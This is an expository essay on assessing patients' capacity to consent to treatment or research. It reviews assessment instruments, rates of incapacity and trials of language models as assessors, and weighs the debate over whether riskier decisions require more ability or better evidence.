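It is harder to establish whether the scores measure capacity, because there is no independent way to find out who has it. In the original trial, patients with schizophrenia scored lower on average than healthy people on understanding and reasoning, and patients with more disorganised thinking or hallucinations scored lower than other patients. Those results are what one would expect if the test worked, but they don't show what score should separate people who have capacity from those who lack it.

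### Cut-offs and the experts behind them

Researchers usually set a cutoff score by comparing scores with experts' judgments of capacity. Scott Kim and colleagues did this for people with Alzheimer's disease who were considering a hypothetical drug trial. Expert clinicians judged whether each person could consent, and the researchers looked for the scores that best reproduced those judgments.

A cut-off derived from expert judgments is only as strict or lenient as those judgments. Suppose three experts judge the same interviews. If researchers count a patient as incapable only when all three experts say so, few patients are counted and the best cut-off is low. If one expert's doubt is enough, more patients are counted and the cut-off rises, even though the patients are the same. A cut-off can make judgments more consistent, but it can't show that the experts were right.

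Other researchers choose a cut-off in advance. Morán-Sánchez, Luna and colleagues (2016), in *Decision-making capacity for research participation among addicted people*, used the research version of the tool with outpatients in Spain who had alcohol or drug problems. They required a score of at least 20 out of 26 for understanding a made-up trial of a headache drug, though the final judgment was clinical. They judged that 32.7 per cent of the patients lacked capacity to consent to the trial.

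The patients' average score was 20.1, almost exactly at the cut-off, so a slightly higher or lower cut-off could have changed the result for many of them. In the comparison group, 16 per cent lacked capacity, though these people had complaints such as high blood pressure or diabetes and no psychiatric disorder. A standard that disqualifies about one in six ordinary patients is hard to reconcile with the requirement that most adults have capacity most of the time. The consent form may have been too difficult, since reading it required about 13 years of schooling. The 32.7 per cent reflects the form and the cut-off as well as the patients' abilities.

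### Other instruments and unaided judgment

Morán-Sánchez and colleagues used the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Clinical Research, or MacCAT-CR. It covers the same four abilities but has 13 questions on understanding, because people joining a trial must understand things that patients need not, such as random assignment to treatments. The maximum scores are 26 for understanding, 6 for appreciation, 8 for reasoning and 2 for choice, and there is no official pass mark. *Assessing children’s competence to consent in research by a standardized tool* cites a review of 23 instruments, which found that the two MacArthur tools had the most empirical support.

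Researchers also use shorter screens. *Promoting successful participation of people living with Alzheimer's disease and related dementias* describes a five-minute one, the University of California, San Diego Brief Assessment of Capacity to Consent. In testing, 89 per cent of people with capacity scored above 14.5, and nobody without capacity did. Such a screen can help identify people who need no further assessment, but a capable person may still score below the cutoff.

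The Aid to Capacity Evaluation is closer to what a busy hospital doctor needs. It prompts the doctor to ask about seven areas of the patient's actual decision, then rate the patient as definitely incapable, probably incapable, probably capable or definitely capable. Its developers had medical residents and senior students use it with 100 patients, excluding those who were clearly capable and agreed to treatment. Independent experts found 37 per cent of the patients incapable. A rating of "probably incapable" multiplied the odds of incapacity by 6.1, raising the probability in this group from 37 to about 78 per cent. A rating of "probably capable" lowered it to about 19 per cent.

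The developers also gave these patients the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short test of memory and orientation. A score of 16 or less out of 30 raised the probability of incapacity from 37 to about 90 per cent, and a score of 24 or more lowered it to about 3 per cent. But a score between 17 and 23 lowered it only to about 29 per cent, so the test was of little help with the patients whose capacity was most in doubt.

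It also tests the wrong things. It might have lowered Mrs Candura's score for her distorted sense of time, although she understood what refusing the amputation meant. It can miss people who have trouble with a decision, too. The addicted patients in Spain averaged 28.2 out of 30 on it, but about a third of them lacked the capacity to decide about joining the trial.

The neuropsychologist Daniel Marson designed another instrument, the Capacity to Consent to Treatment Instrument, for people with Alzheimer's disease. It presents invented medical problems and scores the answers separately against several legal standards. Everyone hears the same stories, so researchers can compare people easily, but a good score doesn't show that a patient understands her own treatment. Marson set the cut-offs by comparison with healthy older people, so a patient with a low score has done unusually poorly for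 her age but may still have capacity.

Marson's work is also a main source of doubt about unaided judgment. In one experiment, clinicians who watched a videotape of capacity assessments agreed with one another no more often than chance. The main error doctors make without an instrument is failing to recognise incapacity. Sessums and colleagues reviewed 43 studies of capacity instruments in *Does this patient have medical decision-making capacity* (2011) and found that doctors were usually right when they judged a patient incapable, but recognised only 42 per cent of the patients who lacked capacity.

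Few clinicians use the instruments. Karneboge and colleagues cite a survey in which only 4 per cent of psychiatrists used tools like the MacCAT-T, and they attribute this to the work of tailoring the MacCAT-T to each patient. *Evaluating Medical Decision-Making Capacity in Practice*, a guide for family doctors, recommends a formal tool such as the Aid to Capacity Evaluation, but gives the supporting evidence its lowest grade.

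### How many patients lack capacity

Sessums and colleagues' review put the rate of incapacity among medical inpatients at 26 per cent. *Decisions, decisions* (Today's Hospitalist, 2019) warns hospital doctors that this group includes "pleasant, cooperative patients". Physician's Weekly reports that the rate among healthy older adults was 2.8 per cent. The review excluded people with severe mental illness, so psychiatric illness cannot explain the hospital figure. Its findings also suggest that the President's Commission was wrong, at least about hospitals, to guess that incapacity was a fairly small problem.

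*A meta-review of literature reviews assessing the capacity of patients* reports that a median of 29 per cent of psychiatric patients lacked capacity for treatment decisions, with the middle half of the studies between 22 and 44 per cent. *Assessments of mental capacity in psychiatric inpatients* found a much higher rate in hospital records, where patients lacked capacity in 63.6 per cent of the admissions that had an assessment. But staff had recorded an assessment for only 14 per cent of admissions with schizophrenia and 6.5 per cent of those with depression or neurotic disorders. They had presumably chosen the patients they were worried about, so the figure cannot be generalised to all psychiatric inpatients. Even so, more than half of the voluntary patients they assessed lacked capacity.

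Doctors seldom assess the capacity of people who agree to treatment, but research can provide some of the missing information. *Decision-making capacity, distress and decisional conflicts of patients with advanced cancer* (2026) reports that researchers at two German university hospitals gave the MacCAT-T by telephone to patients who had consented to cancer treatment but had not yet started it.

### Language models as assessors

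Tailoring and scoring the interview takes time, so some researchers have asked whether language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, could help. *Ethical considerations for the use of artificial intelligence in medical decision making* suggests that these models may suit the task better than it first seems, because they can consider billions of variables at once. This argument is weak where experts disagree about the standard itself, since considering more variables won't settle which verdict is correct.

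Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment*. They wrote short anonymous summaries of the files of 234 adults whom Turkish courts had referred to a hospital board of three specialists, leaving out the board's conclusions. ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each read the summaries and the relevant law, then recommended one of three kinds of guardianship, a legal adviser, or no guardianship for each person.

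Gemini 3 Pro matched the board most often, in 86.3 per cent of cases. But the board had recommended guardianship for mental illness in 65.8 per cent of cases, so a model that always gave that answer would have matched it about two-thirds of the time. Kappa, which allows for this, ranged from 0.60 to 0.73. When the researchers repeated the test a few weeks later, the models mostly gave the same answers.

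The models matched the board in only 29.6 per cent of cases about guardianship for old age, disability or serious illness. Turkish law allows this guardianship only at the person's own request, and the summaries didn't record whether anyone had made one, so the models lacked a fact on which the answer depended. The summaries also included the specialists' findings, such as poor insight and judgment. The study shows that a model can often reach a board's conclusion from the board's observations, which is much easier than reaching it by interviewing a patient. It covered guardianship over a person's affairs, not a particular medical decision.

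idw's *Study Provides Initial Evidence of AI's Potential in Psychopathological Assessment* (2026) reports a test that started from interviews. Ten language models and 108 clinicians, most of them young, identified symptoms in transcripts of psychiatric interviews, and the models were about as accurate as the clinicians. A model that can find symptoms might help an assessor, but symptoms do not settle capacity any more than a diagnosis does.

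*Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) gives a reason to distrust any pass mark that depends on a model's scores. The researchers varied the model and the wording of its instructions, then measured how much the ratings reflected the person being rated, on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaged over the variations, the ratings ranked people fairly dependably (0.82), but the scores themselves were less dependable (0.53). With one model and one set of instructions, the dependability of the scores fell to 0.11. If capacity ratings behaved the same way, a patient could pass with one model and fail with another after giving the same answers.

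## The case for requiring more ability when the stakes are higher

Under the MacCAT-T, the assessor decides how much ability is enough. On the risk-ability scale, which philosophers call the substantive view, the ability required rises with the harm the decision could do, so a patient needs more ability to make a decision that could kill her than one that could only inconvenience her. Of 41 books and articles that argued about risk and capacity between 1984 and 2021, 22 defended this view. An English court endorsed it in Re T (1992).

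The President's Commission had already suggested this approach in 1982, when it accepted a lower level of capacity for decisions with little at stake. It also wanted to protect people like the poker player without questioning every patient who agreed to treatment. A strict threshold, if applied honestly, would disqualify many of those patients, and a lax one would fail to protect people from grave mistakes. A threshold that rises with the stakes avoids both problems.

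### Drane's three standards

The ethicist James Drane developed the idea into three standards in the mid-1980s. Schöne-Seifert (2017) explains them clearly in *Patients’ Decision-Making Competence*, although she rejects the scheme.

The lowest standard applies to decisions with small risks and large benefits, such as taking antibiotics for a urinary infection. A patient meets it if she is conscious and can express consent, even by just going along with the treatment. By this standard, a woman with severe dementia who swallows the tablets when a nurse offers them has consented.

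Drane's middle standard applies to dangerous treatments that offer a patient her only chance of recovery or survival, such as surgery on a torn aorta, the body's main artery. She must understand her condition and the treatment, but she need not be able to examine the choice critically in light of her values. Drane thought some people with mild cognitive impairment would meet this standard.

Drane reserved the highest standard for patients who refuse a treatment with low risk and high benefit. If the woman with the urinary infection refuses the tablets, she risks a fatal blood infection, so Drane would let her refuse only if she were reflective and self-critical and had what he called "mature coping devices". She has severe dementia and cannot meet this standard. Under his standards she can accept the tablets but not refuse them, which many critics find incoherent.

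Drane wanted assessors to avoid both overriding capable people and abandoning incapable ones. But abandoning someone does more damage as the danger grows, so he required more ability for more dangerous decisions.

One objection is that dangerous decisions seem to require more ability only because they are usually more complicated. Schöne-Seifert discusses an example from a paper for physicians, in which a mildly demented patient can decide about antibiotics for a urinary infection but not about complex brain surgery. She points out that the example doesn't make clear whether the patient can't decide about the surgery because it is complex or because it is risky. If complexity is the reason, everyone can agree, since a person needs more ability to understand more information.

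A fairer test compares two decisions that are equally easy to understand. Suppose a patient can refuse antibiotics for a mild infection that will probably clear up, or for one that will probably kill her. In both cases she has to understand that she has an infection, that the tablets would treat it, and what will probably happen without them. Anyone who would require more ability before accepting the second refusal thinks that risk matters apart from how hard the decision is to understand. Defenders of the risk-ability scale have used this reply since the early 1990s, and some of their opponents accept it.

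### What the threshold is for

Drane said little about why concern for a patient's welfare should affect a judgment about her mental abilities. Buchanan and Brock (1986), who had both worked on the Commission's staff, gave a reason in *Deciding for Others*. Because abilities come in degrees, and nothing in a person's mind determines how much is enough, somebody has to choose the threshold. A sensible choice depends on what the threshold is for.

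Buchanan and Brock held that the threshold for capacity separates patients whose own choice binds their doctors from patients for whom a surrogate decides. A low threshold favours self-determination because it lets more people decide, but it exposes more of them to their own bad decisions. Raising it favours well-being but takes decisions away from more people who could have made them. The right level depends on how these gains and losses balance for the particular decision. Someone who chooses badly about nose drops may have a blocked nose for a few days, whereas someone who refuses dialysis for a bad reason may die. Buchanan and Brock therefore concluded that the threshold should be higher when the patient has more to lose.

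This reasoning assumes that a finding of capacity settles who decides. Some philosophers prefer two steps. The assessor first judges whether the patient is able to decide, then asks separately whether others should respect her decision. On their view, risk matters only at the second step. Among the 41 publications, all 12 that clearly took the one-step view defended the risk-ability scale, and none of the 7 that clearly took the two-step view did. Part of the dispute is therefore about how people use the word "capacity". A problem with the two-step view is that it leaves open whether doctors may overrule a patient they have just found capable. On Buchanan and Brock's view they may not, though critics reply that this protection does little for patients if doctors can raise the threshold.

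A more serious difficulty is that self-determination may also matter more when the stakes are higher. Most people care little who chooses their nose drops, but Mrs Candura cared a great deal who decided about her leg. If well-being and self-determination both matter more, the balance between them need not change.

Buchanan and Brock's best reply is the Commission's point that a fatal mistake would damage the poker player's self-determination as well as well-being. This reply is weaker for someone with few plans and only a few months to live, whose main remaining interest may be in controlling how she dies.

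### The trouble with a single level

Another argument for a moving threshold is that any fixed one will give the wrong result for some decisions. Suppose an assessor could measure ability on a scale from 0, for someone in a coma, to 100, for perfect abilities. If she requires a score of 70 for every decision, she will stop a patient who scores 60 from turning down a routine blood test. If she requires only 30, she will let a patient who scores 35 refuse surgery for a burst appendix. A threshold of 50 would still be too strict for many small choices and too lax for some grave ones.

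A strict fixed standard would also affect far more people than hospital patients with obvious impairments, as the cut-off in the Spanish headache-drug study did. The philosopher Govert den Hartogh argues that without a scale that accounts for risk, doctors would have to stop presuming capacity and examine everybody, which he calls "paternalistic in the extreme".

Opponents can reply that a moderate level of ability might be enough for any decision, however grave. Den Hartogh and Brock ask them to specify that level and justify it without mentioning risk, and they think nobody has done so. The challenge is fair, but the risk-ability scale faces a similar one. Its critics complain that most of its defenders say only that more risk requires more capacity, without describing the higher standard. Drane did describe his standards, but a phrase like "mature coping devices" gives a doctor at the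 bedside little guidance.

### Which mistakes each threshold produces

*Risk-Sensitive Assessment of Decision-Making Capacity* (Kim and Berens, 2023) compares fixed and variable thresholds on a scale from 0 to 100 like the one above. People at the low end obviously lack capacity, people at the high end obviously have it, and in between is a zone of uncertainty. Kim and Berens argue that a fixed threshold has to be neutral about risk, so it belongs at the midpoint. A variable threshold is lower for low-risk decisions and higher for high-risk ones.

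They leave the exact positions open, but suppose the fixed threshold is 50 and the variable one is 30 for low-risk decisions and 70 for high-risk decisions. Thomas scores 60 and Jean scores 40. Both are in the zone of uncertainty, so either may or may not have capacity. Under both approaches, Thomas can make low-risk decisions and Jean can't make high-risk ones. The approaches give different answers on whether Thomas can make high-risk decisions and whether Jean can make low-risk ones.

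| | Fixed threshold (50) | Variable threshold (30 or 70) |
|---|---|---|
| Jean, scoring 40, faces a low-risk decision | Someone else decides. If Jean has capacity, she is wrongly overridden. | Jean decides. If she lacks capacity, she is wrongly left unprotected. |
| Thomas, scoring 60, faces a high-risk decision | Thomas decides. If he lacks capacity, he is wrongly left unprotected. | Someone else decides. If Thomas has capacity, he is wrongly overridden. |

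Both approaches take decisions away from some capable people and leave decisions to some incapable people. The fixed threshold takes away small decisions and leaves grave ones, while the variable threshold takes away grave decisions and leaves small ones.

Kim and Berens add that low-risk decisions are much more common than high-risk ones, which changes the totals. Imagine 1,000 decisions, 900 low-risk and 100 high-risk. In each group, one patient in ten scores 40, like Jean, and one in ten scores 60, like Thomas. Suppose that 40 per cent of those who score 40 really have capacity, as do 60 per cent of those who score 60.

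Ninety patients like Jean face low-risk decisions. Under the fixed threshold, none of them may decide, although 36 have capacity. Under the variable threshold, all of them may decide, although 54 lack capacity. Ten patients like Thomas face high-risk decisions. Under the fixed threshold, all of them may decide, although 4 lack capacity. Under the variable threshold, none of them may decide, although 6 have capacity.

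Where the approaches disagree, the fixed threshold therefore wrongly overrides 36 people and the variable threshold only 6. This is the most surprising part of Kim and Berens's defence, because critics usually accuse the risk-ability scale of paternalism, yet it overrides fewer capable people across all decisions.

It also leads to more mistakes altogether, 60 against 40. Its advantage is that in 54 of them, someone is wrongly left to make a low-risk decision and has little to lose. The other 6 are much more serious, because capable people lose control of the most important decisions in their lives.

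Whether that is a good exchange depends on how bad each error is. Thomas probably has capacity (a 60% chance), so overriding him is the smaller expected wrong only if leaving an incapable person to make a grave mistake is more than 1.5 times as bad as overriding a capable one (0.6 divided by 0.4). Many people would accept that weighting when the patient would otherwise die a preventable death at 30. It is less obviously right for a 77-year-old widow who doesn't want to lose her leg.

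The totals also depend on where the fixed threshold is set. Someone who cared a great deal about self-determination could set it at 30 instead of at the midpoint, so that neither Jean nor Thomas was ever overridden. Ten incapable people, rather than four, would then make high-risk decisions. Kim and Berens's result is a strong objection to a fixed threshold in the middle of the scale, but a weaker one to a low threshold.

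It also isn't clear that their comparison favours requiring more ability over requiring better evidence. Saying that Thomas is wrongly overridden assumes that he either has capacity or lacks it, whatever he is deciding. On that assumption, raising the cut-off to 70 looks like a way of being surer about him before letting him take a large risk, which supporters of the risk-evidence scale also want. Kim and Berens disagree, arguing that a threshold that moves with risk best achieves the purpose of an assessment and that raising only the level of scrutiny is not enough. Their comparison makes a good case for taking risk into account, but it does not by itself show that the ability a person needs should change.

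### Roberts on freedom from interference

Most defenders of the risk-ability scale judge risk by a shared idea of what is good for people. Roberts (2017), in *Autonomy, Competence and Non-interference*, judges it by the patient's own values. He argues from freedom rather than protection, because he thinks a finding of competence matters for the right it gives a person to carry out her plans without interference.

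He distinguishes three kinds of interference: checking whether someone is competent, delaying what she wants to do, and stopping her permanently. A competent person needs protection from all three, since endless interviews and delays could ruin her plans almost as thoroughly as a refusal. She earns that protection by being good enough at acquiring knowledge, choosing means that suit her ends, and forming and revising a plan for her life. The riskier the decision is by her own values, the better she must show that she can use these abilities.

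Roberts illustrates this with two people who ask surgeons to remove healthy limbs. The first is a magician who wants his hand amputated. A psychiatrist learns that the magician works as a barista but still dreams of performing full time, does card tricks in his act, and hates accepting help. Losing the hand would damage nearly everything he cares about, so the clinical team sets a high threshold, which he fails to meet. The second, Sandra, has wanted for years to lose her leg. She has tried living with crutches and a wheelchair and accepts the inconvenience. The operation is not especially risky for her, so the team sets a low threshold, which she meets, and she has the operation. The magician could have met that lower threshold too.

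On this account, people are fairly free to make choices that fit their plans, however strange those choices look to a doctor, but they face a harder test when a choice would wreck those plans. This answers the worry that assessors will raise the threshold whenever they dislike a choice better than Drane's account does. Drane's highest standard would probably stop Sandra from having the amputation, because almost any doctor would call it harmful.

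Roberts's method is hard to apply to people who change their minds. If the magician gave up on the stage last week, the psychiatrist has to decide whether to measure the risk against his old ambition or his current values. Kim's test of authentic values has the same problem. Roberts admits that raising the threshold comes close to requiring the magician to live by his own values. He defends this by arguing that autonomy is more than being left alone, but someone who wants to abandon an old plan might reasonably prefer to be left alone. Finding out what a person values also takes interviews and time, so Roberts's method requires some of the interference it is supposed to limit.

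### What assessors do

Doctors in training learn Drane's scale as standard practice. *Revisiting Decision-Making Capacity*, an article for them, explains that a patient may only need to assent to a blood test, but needs great understanding for a procedure with substantial risk and uncertain benefit. In *Is your patient making the ‘wrong’ treatment choice?*, Magid, Dodd and colleagues likewise tell psychiatrists to use a sliding scale that depends on the magnitude of the decision.

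In 2006, Scott Kim, Appelbaum and two colleagues used an experimental video survey to study whether clinicians require more ability when the stakes are higher. According to Kane, Ruck Keene and colleagues (2022), in *Difficult Capacity Cases*, the clinicians endorsed risk-sensitive assessment but differed considerably from one another. Kane and colleagues also cite a 2015 survey in which physicians' general opinions about risk did not match their attitudes to particular cases, and their personal values affected how they took risk into account.

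Kane and colleagues interviewed 26 liaison psychiatrists, who advise the medical and surgical wards of general hospitals, in England, Scotland and New Zealand. The psychiatrists described 73 cases in which they had found capacity hard to judge. Several said that a riskier decision raised the threshold for capacity, and some knew the literature that supports this. Others thought a higher risk required stronger evidence of the same ability. Some were uneasy about any sliding scale, because a patient with dementia who wants to do something risky may have to prove that she has capacity, even though the law presumes that she does. They broadly agreed only that a high risk calls for a more thorough assessment.

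One patient had anorexia and difficulty swallowing, and an assessor had found that she lacked the capacity to decide what to eat. A speech and language therapist then established that certain foods were less likely to choke her than the staff had thought. The psychiatrist who next assessed her found that she had capacity, and felt that the lower risk was an important reason.

The threshold seems to have fallen when the danger did, as the risk-ability scale recommends. But we can't tell from this case whether that made the difference, because other things changed too. A different person did the second assessment, and the staff had meanwhile become more flexible about her mealtimes, which may have helped her think more clearly. The new information also changed what she had to understand. A patient who dismisses a large risk of choking may be failing to appreciate it, whereas a patient who dismisses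 a small one may be sensible.

Buchanan and Brock later argued that a variable standard matches how people ordinarily judge competence. Agreement with current practice or law is the most common argument for the risk-ability scale, appearing in 17 of the 41 publications. Schöne-Seifert objects that the practice is hard to document and that appealing to it won't persuade anyone who thinks it is mistaken. Doctors once commonly took refusal of treatment as a sign of incapacity, and nobody now considers that habit a reason to do so. Doctors' habits also don't carry much authority, because doctors often fail to recognise incapacity without an assessment instrument.

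Their practice is also less uniform than the teaching suggests. *Revisiting Decision-Making Capacity* describes Martha, a 52-year-old woman who refuses surgery for breast cancer, her best chance of a cure, because she hopes to become a model. The article finds that she has capacity because she can give a reason, "though it may be far-fetched". Drane's highest standard, which asks for reflection and self-criticism, would surely require more. The article also describes a 62-year-old man with alcoholism. An ethics consultant found him unable to consent to surgery for a torn aorta but, after he recovered, able to decide to go home. The article says the consultant was right both times because the questions differed in magnitude. But the man's recovery may also explain the different findings, and going home was hardly safe, since his case manager wanted him in a nursing home.

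## The case for a fixed level of ability

Opponents of the risk-ability scale hold that a decision requires the same level of ability whatever the patient stands to lose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates their point with a cooking student who makes a perfect omelette nine times out of ten. If she fails at home, she has scrambled eggs for breakfast, but if she fails in a test, she may lose a place at chef school. Her ability and her one-in-ten chance of failing are the same in both cases.

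Defenders of the scale can accept this and still argue that the school may require more ability while the student's stays the same. It might reasonably want someone who succeeds 99 times in 100. An opponent can answer that the school is then deciding whom to admit, and that it would be strange to conclude that the student can make omelettes at home but not in a test. Similarly, whether a patient can make a decision is a separate question from how much harm others should let her risk.

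Most opponents still think that risk matters somewhere. *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?* covers 41 publications, 12 of which support keeping the required ability fixed but demanding stronger evidence of it when the danger is greater. Mark Wicclair, Gita Cale, DeMarco and Parker are among those who took this position. Charles Culver and Bernard Gert did not support varying either the required ability or the evidence with risk, and would instead let doctors overrule a few competent patients.

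### Competence as a fact about the person

Culver and Gert (1990), in *The Inadequacy of Incompetence*, count a patient as competent if she understands what her doctors have told her, appreciates that it applies to her, and realises that they are asking her to decide. Once she has shown these abilities, she may decide by tossing a coin and still be competent. They argue that the point of assessing her competence is to let her make whatever choice she likes.

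Their best example is a depressed patient who is a doctor. He refuses treatment for an illness that is disabling but won't kill him, and he understands the options as well as the doctors treating him do. By Drane's standards he is competent. Then the illness becomes life-threatening and he refuses again, offering no reasons or only idiosyncratic ones. Drane's highest standard now applies, and the patient fails it. He is now incompetent, although his understanding, beliefs and motives haven't changed.

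In another of Culver and Gert's examples, two experts examine a patient with puzzling symptoms. The first thinks he is in no particular danger and the second thinks he needs tests at once. The patient understands that they disagree, feels no pain, and prefers to wait. The experts agree about everything he has said and understood, yet on Drane's scale the first should call him competent and the second incompetent. Culver and Gert think this shows that the scale measures something other than competence, since doctors' disagreement about a prognosis can't change a patient's abilities.

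Buchanan and Brock could accept all of this, because on their view the threshold can move while the patient stays the same. Wicclair replied that the rule against overruling competent patients then becomes true by definition. If doctors may raise the standard until a patient who makes a dangerous refusal fails it, they can say that they have never overruled a competent patient. Brock answered that the rule would be empty only if assessors could find a patient incompetent simply because they thought it right to set her choice aside, and that on his view they must also find her abilities inadequate. That answer is sound, but it gives little protection to a patient with ordinary abilities, because almost anybody would fail a high enough standard.

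The critics also ask who decides what counts as harm. Cale (1999), in *Continuing the Debate over Risk-related Standards of Competence*, objected that tying competence to outcomes brings value judgments into an assessment of ability, where they don't belong. The legal scholar Elyn Saks made the same complaint about sliding scales in 1991. *Risk and Capacity* (Shipsides, Ruck Keene and Martin, 2023) explains that she was worried about cases where the assessor and the patient disagree about what is valuable, and so about which choice is dangerous. She later allowed a stricter standard for extremely consequential decisions. Roberts's proposal to measure risk by the patient's own values answers much of this objection.

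### Overruling a competent patient

Culver and Gert had to explain why doctors shouldn't let the depressed man die. They describe another patient who has stopped eating and drinking because he wants to die. He knows his doctors think his illness is reversible and that electroconvulsive therapy would probably work, and he understands that he will die without food and fluids. He once enjoyed life but no longer wants a cure. Culver and Gert think almost everybody would agree that his doctors may put in a drip against his will, but they also think he is competent. If his mood lifted a little and he agreed to treatment, nobody would question his competence, although he would know no more than before.

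They would therefore let doctors overrule a competent refusal when it is seriously irrational, meaning that the patient faces death or grave permanent injury and neither he nor anyone else gains enough to make up for it. Doctors could not overrule a patient whose reason a significant group of competent people regards as adequate. They presumably could not have overruled Mrs Candura, since many people would understand a widow who preferred death to losing her leg and ending up in a nursing home.

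The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Culver and Gert as willing to call a patient incompetent when she refuses electroconvulsive therapy out of terror. But in 1990 they held that a very similar patient was competent and that his doctors should treat him anyway.

In *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?*, Govert den Hartogh argues that this position differs only verbally from the risk-ability scale. Both sides consider the patient's abilities and the danger before they decide whether his refusal stands, and Culver and Gert merely consider them one after the other. He is right that the same patients could end up with a drip, but the wording changes what doctors have to justify. A doctor who follows Culver and Gert must say openly that she is overruling a capable man and must show that his choice is pointless, while a doctor who uses the risk-ability scale can simply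 report that he lacked capacity. The drawback of Culver and Gert's position is that courts and hospitals would have to give up the simple rule that a competent adult's refusal is final, and doctors may use the exception more often than Culver and Gert intended.

### Requiring better evidence

Wicclair, DeMarco and others keep the required level of ability fixed and let risk affect how much evidence of it is needed, an approach called the risk-evidence scale. Shipsides and colleagues illustrate it with two men recovering from head injuries, each of whom wants to make a speculative investment. One would risk a tiny part of his savings and the other nearly all of them. Both need the same level of ability, but a judge might find the first man capable on rather thin evidence and would want more and clearer evidence about the second.

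This short calculation reconstructs why someone who believes in a fixed standard might assess people this way. The numbers are only for illustration. Let p be the probability, given the evidence so far, that a patient meets the fixed standard, H the harm of honouring his choice if he does not, and W the wrong of overriding him if he does.

If the assessor honours the choice, there is a probability of 1 − p that the patient is incapable, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × H. If she overrides it, there is a probability of p that he is capable, so the expected cost is p × W. Honouring the choice is better when

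(1 − p) × H < p × W

Adding p × H to both sides gives H < p × (H + W), and dividing by H + W gives

p > H / (H + W)

Suppose W is 10 throughout. The table shows how sure the assessor must be as the harm grows.

| Decision | H | Calculation | How probable capacity must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a routine blood test | 1 | 1 / 11 | 0.09 |
| Refusing physiotherapy after a hip operation | 10 | 10 / 20 | 0.5 |
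| Refusing antibiotics for an infection that will probably kill | 90 | 90 / 100 | 0.9 |

Suppose an assessor talks once with Walter, a tired and rather deaf man of 80, and thinks it 60 per cent likely that he meets the standard. She should let him refuse the blood test and the physiotherapy. She should not yet let him refuse the antibiotics, but she has good reason to find his hearing aid and come back after he has slept. If the second conversation raises her estimate to 95 per cent, she must let him refuse the antibiotics too.

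With complete evidence, the probability p that a person meets the fixed standard is either 0 or 1. If it is wrong at all to override a capable person, the threshold H / (H + W) is less than 1, however large H is. Under the risk-evidence scale, then, someone known to meet the fixed standard can always make their own choice. Under the risk-ability scale, they may not be able to, because that scale may require more ability when the danger is great.

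Uncertain evidence makes this difference hard to see. The psychiatrist Alec Buchanan suggested in *Mental capacity, legal competence and consent to treatment* (2004) that people require more capacity for serious decisions because they want more room for error. Suppose the fixed standard is a score of 50 and an interview can be wrong by up to 15 points either way. An assessor who wants to be sure will ask for 65 before she lets a patient refuse a life-saving operation, though she may accept 50 for a blood test. She is allowing for measurement error, though she appears to be raising the standard. If a better interview is never wrong by more than 5 points, she can accept 55. She will then let a patient who scores 60 refuse the operation, whereas an assessor whose standard for dangerous decisions is 70 still will not.

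Ian Wilks, who defended the risk-ability scale, doubted that the two scales differ in practice. He responded to Wicclair's objections in *The Debate over Risk‐related Standards of Competence* (1997). Cale's paper was a reply to Wilks, as was Wicclair's *The Continuing Debate over Risk-related Standards of Competence* (1999). Wicclair maintained that the scales differ significantly, and Parker agreed with him.

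Wilks has a point about hurried assessments. In an emergency, an assessor with only one interview will be stricter about dangerous choices on either scale, and the same patients will probably fail. The choking case that Kane and colleagues reported is also consistent with both scales. When the danger turned out to be smaller, the psychiatrist may have lowered the standard or decided that the existing evidence was now good enough. The scales can give different results when assessors have time to know someone well. A woman with a mild and stable intellectual disability may clearly meet the fixed standard, though only by a small margin. If she does, more interviews can only help her on the risk-evidence scale, but on the risk-ability scale they may confirm that she falls short of the higher standard for a dangerous choice.

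The evidence view has gained support recently. Pugh (2025) defends a version he calls a "quality of evidence" view. No publication in the systematic review criticised the idea that riskier decisions require better evidence, though many criticised the risk-ability scale. But the risk-evidence scale can also lead assessors to override many capable people. With H at 90, an assessor should override a patient who seems 85 per cent likely to be capable. Among 100 such patients, the assessor would override about 85 capable people to protect 15 others. That could be justified if the harm is nine times as bad as the wrong of overriding a capable person, but it is hardly gentler than the risk-ability scale.

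Keeping W at 10 is also a large assumption, since self-determination may matter more when the stakes are higher. If W rose to 90 along with H, the assessor would need a probability of only 0.5, as for the physiotherapy. So the calculation supports stricter proof for dangerous decisions only if the harm of a mistaken choice grows faster than the wrong of taking the choice away.

The presumption of capacity raises a further difficulty. Mrs Candura's daughter had to prove that her mother was incompetent. On the risk-evidence scale, with H at 90, she would only have had to show a more than one-in-ten chance of incompetence. *Justifying risk-related standards of capacity via autonomy alone* (2021) tries to make the presumption part of the solution, arguing that the presumption and the reasonable person standard together make assessors look for different amounts of evidence in different cases.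 This could work if a choice that few reasonable people would make counted as evidence of incapacity, but the fixed standard was meant to prevent unusual choices from counting against the people who make them.

English law may avoid the problem. Shipsides and colleagues argue that the Mental Capacity Act 2005 adopts neither scale. They say it lets assessors respond to risk partly by putting more time, money and expert advice into the assessment when the stakes are high, which they call a risk-investment scale. The liaison psychiatrists in Kane and colleagues' study broadly agreed with this approach, and assessors can follow it without settling the dispute about standards of ability or proof.

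### Harder decisions and riskier ones

A fixed standard can require that a patient be able to understand and weigh whatever her decision involves. She will need more ability to meet that standard when the decision is more complicated, even if the risk is the same. Wicclair suggested that people notice this and wrongly attribute it to risk, because dangerous treatments are often complicated.

Mellgard and Gligorov develop this suggestion into a full account in *Complexity, not Severity*. They argue that the usual sliding scale confuses a decision's urgency, the severity of its consequences and its complexity, and that only complexity should affect the threshold. Deciding whether to have an inflamed appendix removed is simple partly because the stakes are so high, as the patient will probably live with the operation and may die without it. Choosing between two kinds of chemotherapy with similar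 side effects and small benefits is much harder, though refusing either might do little harm. Appointing someone to make one's medical decisions is fairly easy, but the choice could affect the rest of one's life.

They also argue that how hard a decision is depends on who is making it, citing research on dementias that mainly affect memory, especially Alzheimer's disease. Early in these illnesses, patients have trouble forming new memories but can still repeat a phone number, do long division and remember their childhood. Studies that combined memory and reasoning tests with capacity interviews found that the tests predicted understanding better than the other abilities. In one, patients with mild to moderate dementia at first had trouble mainly with understanding, but nine months later also had trouble with appreciation and reasoning.

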